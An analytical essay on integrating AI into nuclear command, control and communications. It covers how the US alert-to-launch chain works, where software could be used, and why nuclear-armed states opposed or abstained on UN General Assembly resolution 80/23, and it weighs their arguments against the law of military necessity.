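# Military necessity and the freedom to integrate AI into nuclear forces

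## How nuclear forces are commanded and where AI enters

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most say that a human will decide whether to use them. But at the United Nations they have opposed or abstained on a call for limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and carry their orders. Military planners call these systems nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a term that covers people and procedures as well as equipment. NC3 and the long-range nuclear weapons it serves make up a country's strategic forces.

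Those who want to keep the freedom to use AI in nuclear forces sometimes appeal to military necessity. The law of war defines the term narrowly, permitting only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires and that no other rule forbids. In arguments about technology, people use it loosely to mean that a country cannot defend itself without some capability. The strength of the appeal depends on which part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is involved, because software can enter at nearly every step between a satellite and a missile silo, and the consequences of an error range from a wasted spare part to a war.

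The United States publishes far more about its NC3 than other nuclear powers do, so this section follows the American system in detail. The air force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, according to the retired US general Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Two requirements govern all of these systems. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, which engineers call positive control, and never work without that order, which they call negative control. A change that strengthens one can easily weaken the other.

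### One alert, from sensor to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), by a former Pentagon space adviser, follows an imagined crisis between Russia and NATO through the American system. Missiles fired from another continent may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and missiles fired from a submarine may leave only minutes. If the president means to fire before the warheads land, everything described below has to happen in that time.

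Detection comes first, and the earliest sign of an attack will probably come from infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the short routes over the pole, and others on Cape Cod and in California are there to detect missiles launched at sea. Under American procedure, operators look for confirmation from independent sensors that work on different physical principles, since a fault that causes a false reading on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same time. The United States is more exposed to missiles from the south because it shut its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia.

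Officers then judge what the sensors have found in a scripted series of conference calls. This can be difficult because a real launch can resemble a decoy, an atmospheric effect or a false signal planted by a network intruder. In the first call, they assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack strengthens, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. The last conference is for overseeing the sending of orders. Each step also gives officers a chance to stop. In 1979, when a training tape produced a false warning of Soviet attack, officers held a threat assessment conference and did not go on to the next stage.

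In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president alone. Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, endorsed that rule in his 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses a prepared strike or an option that STRATCOM's planners have adapted to the crisis.

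The Pentagon's command centre turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary military radio and aircraft that trail long wire antennas. The aircraft transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive the order without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must agree at each point, and no one person knows enough to complete the procedure.

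What happens next depends on the weapon. Crews of land-based missiles can fire quickly, but nobody can disable a missile after launch. Commanders can recall bombers. Submarines are the hardest to find and the hardest to reach by radio. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock, the permissive action link, which opens only to an authenticated code. Hays notes that its designers meant it to slow the process down. If the country has already been struck, NC3 must also establish which forces survive and which links still work, so that the president knows which forces can still receive orders.

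### What the minutes are for

A government would try to do all this in a quarter of an hour because it fears a counterforce attack, one aimed at nuclear weapons and command posts rather than cities. Missile silos do not move, and an enemy knows where they are. A government that expects to lose its silo-based missiles has a reason to fire them after warning but before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch under attack. Hays uses that name for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier one launch on tactical warning. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions or ride out the whole attack.

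A state with second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, so it is under much less pressure to launch quickly. This capability usually depends on submarines, which are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. When each side has such a force and knows that the other does too, neither gains much by attacking first. Analysts call the result strategic stability, meaning that no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more arms.

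The argument from speed is strongest for a sudden, large attack on fixed missiles, and much weaker for a president who trusts his submarines to survive. Shanahan notes that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. But the United States also plans for attacks that would leave little time to decide. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he opposed lowering the alert level of the land-based missiles, which he called the most responsive part of the force.

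Human control is usually described with three terms. A human is in the loop when an action cannot happen unless a person authorises it, as when a launch crew turns keys. A human is on the loop when the action goes ahead automatically unless someone stops it, as with a ship's defensive gun set to fire by itself while a sailor watches. A human is out of the loop when the machine completes the action alone. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a 2025 paper on autonomous weapons in which India's government used "out of the loop" for weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human involvement.

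Each label can describe only a single action, not a whole command system. A president may be in the loop for the launch order while software earlier in the process discards radar tracks that no person sees.

### The software and where it could go

People in this debate use "AI" for things with little in common. At a workshop in February 2025, about thirty specialists, some from government, distinguished rule-based programs, machine learning and generative AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

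A rule-based program follows instructions that engineers wrote, such as the minimum plume temperature that triggers an alarm, and an engineer can in principle trace why it raised one. Such software is as old as NC3. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to track aircraft from radar data. Early missile-warning radars filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites were matching infrared signatures to pick out missile plumes from the background.

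In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give a program many examples, and it adjusts its internal settings until it sorts them correctly. A model trained for one task, such as telling a missile's trajectory from debris, can outperform hand-written rules, but it is hard to work out why it gave a particular answer. It also depends on its examples, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained on vast amounts of text. They can summarise intelligence reports or draft a list of options, but the results can be poor even when they read fluently.

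The table lists possible uses of AI that Hays and the Federation of American Scientists workshop discuss, along with the kind of software that would suit each task. It does not record what any government has installed.

| Stage | What software could do | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Combine satellite and radar data; reject debris and solar reflections | Rules; trained models |
| Assessment | Flag anomalies; estimate whether a launch is an attack | Trained models |
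| Conference and decision | Summarise reports; predict an adversary's reaction; propose options | Language models; trained models |
| Planning and targeting | Identify targets; match weapons to them; revise plans in a crisis | Trained models; rules |
| Sending the order | Detect jamming and reroute messages; check that a signal is genuine | Rules; trained models |
| Execution | Monitor weapon status; spot irregularities in authentication | Rules; trained models |
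| After a strike | Assess damage; estimate which forces and links survive | Trained models |
| At all times | Predict equipment failures; defend networks; play the adversary in training | All of them |

The stage of command at which AI is used is a poor guide to the danger on its own. Workshop participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses, but they had rule-based software in mind. Hays puts threat assessment in his highest risk class when an opaque or unverified model drives it and reduces the time for human decision. These ratings don't really conflict, because in the first case engineers can inspect how the software filters data for officers who have other sensors to consult, while in the second a model's output replaces the officers' judgement.

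Some of the less dramatic entries deserve more attention. A network that automatically reroutes messages around a jammed link may leave out someone who should have been on the call. Hays rates this a medium risk because authority could shift in practice without anyone deciding that it should. On weapon locks, software could catch a forged authentication that a tired crew would miss, but it could also remove the delay that the locks are meant to impose.

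Predicting when an antenna will fail is among the safest uses of AI in this field, and both sources treat maintenance as low risk. Decision support, which includes software that summarises information, predicts an adversary's moves or proposes options, is high risk even though a person still makes the choice. The workshop's participants thought AI safest where there is real data, a clear measure of success and time for someone to check the output. None of these conditions is met when software predicts what a rival leader will do in the next ten minutes.

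The pressure for machine learning will probably grow first at the sensors, because they will produce more data, of uneven quality. The United States is moving from a few large, expensive warning satellites to many smaller ones in several orbits, because the large ones are easy targets. The older infrared satellites have passed a formal certification for nuclear use, but many of the newer systems have not. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to the lower-quality data and how anyone can certify a learned model that blends it with the rest, but he doesn't settle either question.

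### What is publicly known in 2026

In the United States, the clearest official statement of intent came in March 2025 from General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM. He told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions, and that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He also promised that a human would stay in the loop. According to Hays, the government has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

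Accounts of present use differ, partly because "AI" can mean different things. The Federation of American Scientists report states that the United States already uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for instance to fuse early-warning data. It describes work on machine learning as likely and any plan for generative AI as unclear. Shanahan, writing a few months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. If he means learned models in the decision chain, the two accounts of current use are mostly compatible. But his claim about intentions is too strong, because Cotton had described an ambition of that kind in testimony that Shanahan quotes.

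Despite ambitions to bring AI into nuclear forces, it has not so far been a priority. In June 2026 the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as on the cyber defence of NC3, but the department was putting its effort into AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought much of American NC3 was too old to run modern AI at all, which gave the government time to set rules before new equipment arrived. They knew of no official guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that Correll, by now STRATCOM's commander, has since listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's simultaneous tasks, alongside the renewal of NC3. In those remarks he did not indicate how much of that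 AI is meant for nuclear command.

AI can influence a nuclear decision even in a supporting role. The Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in intelligence analysis and planning, which shape what a president would be told in a crisis. Shanahan worries most about this indirect route. An analyst might use a language model on a conventional problem, and the summary might then go into a wider assessment without the officers who brief the president knowing that a model was involved. Shared equipment further blurs the boundary between conventional and nuclear systems, since the satellites certified to carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic.

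American use of AI is more open outside nuclear command, in work that does not directly affect who orders a launch. Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes an official strategy to use AI in designing, manufacturing and monitoring nuclear warheads. She also finds signs that AI is used in maintaining B-52 bombers. The national laboratories use OpenAI's models.

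China has said little officially about how it commands its nuclear forces. In a November 2025 white paper, the government described a "lean and effective" nuclear force with early warning, command and control, and rapid response, and repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A state would also need early warning and rapid response to fire before incoming missiles land, but it is an inference that China wants them for that purpose. A study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which Saalman cites, concludes that nuclear orders would most likely pass straight from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, to the launch units.

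Chinese technical papers, contracts and press reports show AI research and purchases in areas close to nuclear warning, but they do not show that any of the software is used in the nuclear chain of command. In 2015, a state aerospace company began work on using deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, to recognise targets from several radars at once. Researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to the target. The armed forces use the language model DeepSeek for non-combat support, and military researchers have connected an experimental system to two commercial language models.

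Lists of Chinese weapons that supposedly contain AI call for caution. In her summary, Saalman includes the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, among the systems into which China has integrated AI. In her fuller discussion, she says only that AI would improve the missile's precision. She writes that the bombers may have some AI. Readers who find such a list second-hand should check what the original source claims about each weapon.

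India's government set out its nuclear command structure in 2003. Only a Political Council led by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and an Executive Council led by the national security adviser carries out its directions. Officials have said very little about AI in that structure. The defence ministry's long 2022 survey of military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman reports that Indian envoys to the UN refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear forces with her. The firmest public evidence is a February 2025 statement by the director of a state missile laboratory that it used AI to streamline production, including of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. The idea that AI helps to manage systems aboard India's nuclear vessels is an inference from a wider naval programme.

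Russia's best-known system in this field is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to pass on a launch order if the leadership is dead. Gebara (2026) told the US Congress in April that Russia's nuclear modernisation includes an autonomous, nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. This is an American official's description of a rival's arsenal, and it concerns a delivery vehicle rather than the command system. A self-steering torpedo may still need a human order to leave its submarine, and outsiders cannot infer from its guidance what software informs that order. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

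## Why some states want to keep the option open

In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly took its first vote on AI in nuclear command. The resolution it adopted, 80/23, is not binding and bans no software, but six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it and the other three abstained. Governments say little about their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so their diplomats' brief explanations of these votes are among the best public evidence of why they want to remain free to use AI in these systems.

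### What the Assembly asked for

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to tell other states how they carry out these policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing forums, and puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the session that began in September 2026.

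Although the Assembly used the word "demands", its text is legally a recommendation. The Assembly did not define AI, human control or oversight, identify any part of NC3 where governments should not use AI, or propose inspections. A government could let a language model draft strike options for its president and still say that it complied, as long as it believed that people remained in control. The paragraph on published policies addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term that in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) covers only the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. If the term has the same meaning here, the Assembly did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything, although its opening demand applies to everyone.

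Most of the reasoning is in the preamble, where the Assembly warned that AI could weaken human control and shorten the time for a response. In the sixth paragraph, it listed technical weaknesses that could contribute to an unintended launch, including malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and hallucinations (fluent but false output). The preamble mentions benefits only for nuclear disarmament, where AI might help with verification and transparency.

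Mexico led the drafting and began consultations in July 2025. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as putting the draft forward with Mexico, and Bolivia and Brazil among the later sponsors. The sponsors wanted to make an unintended nuclear war less likely while disarmament remains out of reach. Mexico's delegate stressed at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the draft would cost nothing and create no new body or process. Egypt voted for the draft but said at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that it regretted how much ambition the drafters had given up in seeking agreement. The nuclear-armed states therefore rejected a text that Mexico had already softened, partly for their sake.

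### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted on the text first, on 31 October 2025. The transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025) records 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Of the nine, only the Central African Republic had not voted against the text in committee. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

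The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, shows that the paragraph on technical weaknesses passed by 94 to 8, with 47 abstentions. Seven states voted against the other paragraph, which only puts the subject on the next year's agenda.

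On the same day in December, the Assembly voted on two other texts about military AI. Resolution 80/58 covers military AI in general and set up informal talks in Geneva. The other text concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. The table compares the votes of the nine nuclear-armed states. "Not opposed" means that a state either voted in favour or did not vote.

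| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general | Lethal autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| United Kingdom | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| China | Abstained | Not opposed | Abstained |
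| India | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |

Four of the nine voted against all three texts. France and the United Kingdom opposed only the one on nuclear command, which suggests that they were protecting their nuclear forces and did not object to UN talks on military AI in general. The American votes are harder to interpret because US policy had just changed. Only Russia and North Korea opposed an earlier resolution on military AI in the First Committee in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. By 2025 the Trump administration was rejecting any UN role in governing AI, so the United States might have voted against resolution 80/23 regardless of its provisions on nuclear weapons.

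Some states opposed the resolution even though it forbids little. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued in January 2026 that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how states should behave, and that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against this. This is an inference about their motives, but a reasonable one. Diplomats often cite old resolutions when they negotiate new ones, and a state that has voted for "human control and oversight" of its whole command system will find it harder to reject the phrase in a treaty.

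The disagreement continued at the Security Council in September 2026, where the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, as CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports. In November a committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, for Russia's own resolution on sharing AI technology, which expressly excludes military uses. In early December, 75 states meeting to review the treaty that bans nuclear weapons warned about AI in nuclear command and called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

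### The benefits they do not want to lose

Governments explained their votes on resolution 80/23 at three meetings between 30 October and 3 November 2025. France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments objected that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI applications. They also repeated that they would keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. They said nothing else about the draft in the statement, which also dealt with about ten others. RSIS takes them to have meant benefits for NC3, but they did not say which benefits they meant.

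India went a little further, saying that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a technology as a whole. It also said that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons. Japan, which relies on American nuclear forces for protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. It praised Mexico's efforts and offered to keep talking.

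These governments had a reasonable complaint about the wording. The only benefits mentioned in the text concern disarmament, and it does not say that better software might help officers recognise a false alarm. But several states that shared the complaint supported the resolution anyway. Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, said the text needed more balance but voted for it. Switzerland wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and thought the sixth preambular paragraph confused faults common to all digital systems with those peculiar to AI. It abstained on that paragraph but voted for the resolution as a whole. The omission of other benefits can therefore explain why a government was unhappy with the draft, but it hardly explains a vote against it.

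Advocates outside government have been more willing to say what the benefits might be. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an enemy would react to an American strike. He imagines a model of Chinese decision-making that includes profiles of individual leaders, the forces on each side and what each side believes is at stake. In his example, planners ask the model what would happen if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. It gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. If the president ordered a response to a Chinese nuclear strike, a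 commander could also use the model to look for the option most likely to end the war. Peters would treat the model's output as one input among others and never let it choose the response.

The figures are invented for illustration, but real predictions would be hard to test because the United States and China have never fought such a war. Nobody could find out whether the 10% should have been 1% or 30%. Peters's conclusion that it would be irresponsible not to use AI depends on whether AI can predict an adversary better than people can. His proposal is compatible with resolution 80/23, since he keeps humans in charge of the decision and the Assembly did not ask anyone to give up decision support. A government that wanted only what Peters wants could have voted in favour, perhaps with a statement explaining how it understood "control".

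### Unsettled words and the choice of forum

Of the resolution's opponents, Russia explained its position most fully. Its delegate told the United Nations committee on 30 October that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the rest of strategic stability, and that the states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion. He called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" mean. Until they did, he said, any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings. India also said that states lacked a common understanding of the concepts, and concluded that the subject needed more deliberation.

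The best objection to the text itself is that "human control" and "AI" are unclear. Human control over a command system could mean that a person authorises every launch, or that a person supervises every program that discards a radar track. Warning systems would have failed the second standard for decades. RSIS uses "AI" only for systems trained on data, whereas the Federation of American Scientists includes rule-based programs that the United States already uses. Switzerland, which voted in favour, agreed that the drafters had not dealt with what is special about human control of nuclear weapons.

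But the lack of agreed definitions is an odd reason to vote against this resolution, because in its third paragraph the Assembly calls on states to develop common understandings. A government that wants definitions first should want those talks to begin. Russia wants them held elsewhere. Three days before the vote explanation, Vorontsov (2025) set out Russia's general position on military AI in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He preferred the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva and the UN Disarmament Commission, praised both for deciding by consensus, and objected to smaller "summits" on military AI that Russia does not attend. Consensus protects a state from rules it has not accepted, but it also lets one state stop the rest. The 2026 conference to review the NPT ended in May without agreement, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts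 Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). If states may not make commitments until they have agreed definitions, and any state can block the definitions, commitments could be delayed indefinitely.

In his speech, Vorontsov also saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on weapons that use AI, which he said could be more accurate than human operators and could reduce the harm that weapons do. He accepted human control as an important limitation but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, adding that "direct control should not be the only option". He was talking about AI weapons in general, so his remarks are not a statement of Russian policy on nuclear launch. Applied to nuclear command, though, the principle would allow a human to be "on the loop", supervising the system and able to intervene, without having to approve each action.

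### Secrecy, scope and sovereignty

China abstained on the resolution and on both of the separate paragraphs. Its delegate found "commendable elements" in the aim of reducing nuclear risk, but objected that some paragraphs placed undue emphasis on the dangers of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as NC3 without addressing the legitimate concerns of the nuclear-weapon states. He did not list those concerns, but China's remarks on another draft at the same session suggest what they were. China argued that states have nuclear forces of different sizes and face different threats, so each should decide for itself how much to disclose. A state with a smaller arsenal does have more to fear from an enemy who learns how its warning and command systems work. The drafters had tried to address this worry by making the reports voluntary and subject to national security, but this evidently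 did not satisfy China.

Pakistan abstained, but its main criticism was that the resolution covered too little. In Pakistan's view, the danger also comes from decision-support tools and autonomous weapons outside nuclear command, which could escalate a conflict in a region where both sides have nuclear weapons. It also told the United Nations committee that the text overlooked differences in what states publish about NC3, a position close to China's. Pakistan voted for the paragraph on technical weaknesses and for keeping the subject on the agenda, and it said that only humans should decide on nuclear use. Although it appears in every list of nuclear states that withheld support, its request for a wider discussion is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid outside interference.

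The United States objected on grounds of sovereignty in a separate vote, on the resolution about military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology and American forces, which it said would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It called itself the "gold standard" for military AI, citing the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, and offered to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this position with President Trump's call to win a race for global dominance in AI and similar warnings from technology executives.

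The American statement is an exaggerated description of that resolution, which provided for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, to support informal exchanges in Geneva and write a factual summary. The United States was objecting to where such talks might lead. Its objection also differs from those of India and Russia, which argue that a rule is premature. Better definitions would weaken their argument, but better drafting would not satisfy a government that denies the UN any authority over the subject.

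The Pentagon has made a similar demand at home. In 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, over the company's request for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to let a supplier restrict its lawful use of the software and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. A company's contract terms raise different problems from a UN resolution, since a government can usually find another supplier. But in both cases the United States insisted that its own laws and policies were sufficient and that outsiders should not add further limits.

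Israel and North Korea did not explain their votes on resolution 80/23, but their speeches about other drafts at these meetings offer a basis for guessing their reasons. North Korea described its nuclear weapons as a guarantee of its sovereignty and existence that no resolution may question. Israel criticised disarmament efforts that ignore states' security conditions. Neither mentioned AI in nuclear command. Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Argentina, Burundi or the Central African Republic either.

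### The combined argument

No government has put all these reasons together, and some of them fit together badly. A defender of freedom of action could nonetheless build a stronger case from them than any one delegation made:

1. A state's survival may depend on its nuclear forces, so giving up a capability that turns out to be essential could be a fatal mistake.
2. Nobody knows what AI will be able to do for warning, communications or planning, and it may make nuclear forces safer as well as more effective.
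3. Rivals may adopt it in secret, and a state that had bound itself might find out too late.
4. Governments have not agreed on what "AI" and "human control" mean. A rule written now would either forbid harmless software or be so vague that only scrupulous states felt bound by it.
5. The gravest danger is that a machine decides to launch, and a pledge of human control already rules that out.
6. States should therefore refuse, at least for now, any international limit on AI in NC3 that goes beyond such a pledge.

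India came closest to stating the first premise when it explained its abstention on a resolution about the ethics of nuclear weapons and spoke of the "sovereign responsibility of States to protect their security in a nuclearized global order". The second premise combines remarks by India, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the fourth comes mainly from Russia. The fifth draws on what the three Western powers, India and Pakistan said about human decisions. No state gave the third premise when explaining its vote on resolution 80/23, but analysts attribute this kind of reason to governments, and governments may well hold it.

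The argument is persuasive against a sweeping ban, such as a treaty to remove all machine learning from early warning. Early warning is one of the areas where engineers have at least some real data, from missile tests and space launches, and where independent sensors can expose a model's mistakes. A ban might remove software that would have caught a false alarm, and it would rest on a definition that states still dispute. Even a government with no ambition to automate anything important would be sensible to refuse such a treaty.

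The same argument is much weaker against resolution 80/23, because the Assembly demanded human control and, by the fifth premise, the objectors have already promised that. To justify voting against the resolution, they need to show that it requires more than they pledged. In one respect it does, since the Assembly demanded control over the whole command system and most pledges cover only the decision to use the weapons. A government planning software that reroutes messages around a jammed link, with no person approving each change, could reasonably wonder whether it would be in breach. But this worry is least convincing from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose formula already covers the actions that inform and execute a decision. It would be more convincing from India, which promised only that humans would take the decision, but India abstained rather than voting against.

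The fourth and fifth premises also conflict. If the term "human control" is too vague for a resolution, it is also too vague for a pledge to settle anything. A defender can reply that a government knows what it means by its own promise and needs an agreed definition only when other states will judge its conduct. This is fair, but a promise that only its author can interpret does little to reassure a rival. Russia avoids the inconsistency by distrusting all declarations in this field until the terms are clear, but it then has to give up the fifth premise, which leaves its argument with no assurance about the worst case.

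Survival is a reason for caution about both forgoing AI and adopting it, because a state can lose a war for lack of a useful system or be destroyed because its own system, or its enemy's, raised a false alarm. Each state that keeps the option open has to accept that its rivals will too. If one government accepts the third premise, all the others should as well, which makes the secret adoption that each fears more likely. Whether that is worse than being bound by a limit that a rival might evade depends on how much the technology helps, how often it fails and whether anyone can check what others have installed.

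The six opponents kept open the option to adopt AI, but uncertainty about the technology is also a reason to keep open the option of doing without it. Software that has spread through a command network may be hard to remove, and officers who have trained with it may no longer be able to work quickly without it. A government that takes the second premise seriously therefore has as much reason to delay putting AI into the critical parts of NC3 as to delay signing an agreement about it.

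It also matters whether states that said "for now" meant it. Japan's and India's abstentions look temporary, because both governments asked for more discussion and could change their votes if the concepts became clearer. Russia also said the timing was bad, but its attachment to consensus makes it hard to say when the time would be right. The American objection is to UN authority and does not depend on timing. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That is broadly accurate, but it makes the nuclear states sound more united than they were. Some of them might accept a better text, while at least one would probably reject any text from the Assembly.

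### What military necessity means in law

In explaining their votes on resolution 80/23, delegations cited security considerations, legitimate concerns and sovereignty, but none used the phrase "military necessity". Observers often summarise such reasons as a claim of necessity, which makes them sound like legal arguments, but the legal principle supports these states less than that summary suggests.

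The classic definition of military necessity comes from the Lieber Code, instructions that the jurist Francis Lieber wrote for the Union army in the American Civil War and that President Lincoln issued in 1863. Article 14 limits military necessity to measures that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful under the laws and customs of war. An action that would merely help to win does not qualify, nor does an indispensable one that another rule forbids. This definition permits violence that would otherwise be a crime, such as killing enemy soldiers, but forbids violence that serves no military purpose.

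Some German writers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries held a rival view, *Kriegsraison*, according to which extreme necessity could override the laws of war altogether. American military tribunals at Nuremberg rejected it after the Second World War. In the Hostages case of 1948, which concerned German generals in south-eastern Europe and Norway, the judges held that military necessity does not justify breaking a positive rule. In the Krupp case, decided the same year, another tribunal reasoned that armies need the laws of war most when their situation is desperate, so letting each side drop those laws whenever it felt desperate would abolish them.

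Necessity excuses some conduct where the rule makes an exception for it. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for example, forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Lothar Rendulic, a general tried in the Hostages case, had laid waste to the far north of Norway because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were pursuing him. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had made an honest judgment based on the facts as they appeared to him at the time. So the law gives a commander some room for error when he must decide quickly on poor information. But this applies to a particular act in a war, and the judges did not have to decide which tools a government may acquire in peacetime or which agreements it should sign.

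International law comes closest to a special rule for national survival in the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this was so "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote carried it. Advocates of nuclear deterrence often cite the passage, and it lends some weight to the first premise of the combined argument, because the court treated survival as a special consideration.

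But the court left the question open rather than granting permission. The question was also about using nuclear weapons, so an answer would not settle what software may inform the decision to use them. A government that relies on the passage about survival can hardly ignore the judges' unanimous findings in the same opinion that any use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with the law of armed conflict, and that states have a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

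States have long taken military necessity into account when agreeing to restrict weapons. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of mainly European powers gave up small explosive bullets, saying that they were fixing the technical limits at which "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity". They weighed necessity when deciding where the limit should be, but it did not exempt any of them from having one. Vorontsov's own speech follows this tradition more closely than one might expect, because he listed military necessity among the restrictions that the law already places on AI weapons, to support his claim that no new restrictions are needed.

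That claim is weaker for nuclear command than for ordinary weapons. Vorontsov pointed to article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the protocol. France and the United Kingdom have, but both declared that its new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. Even where the duty applies, lawyers can disagree about whether a program that filters satellite data or summarises intelligence is a "weapon, means or method of warfare". Existing law has many rules on which targets a government may strike, but almost none on how reliable a model should be before its output reaches the president.

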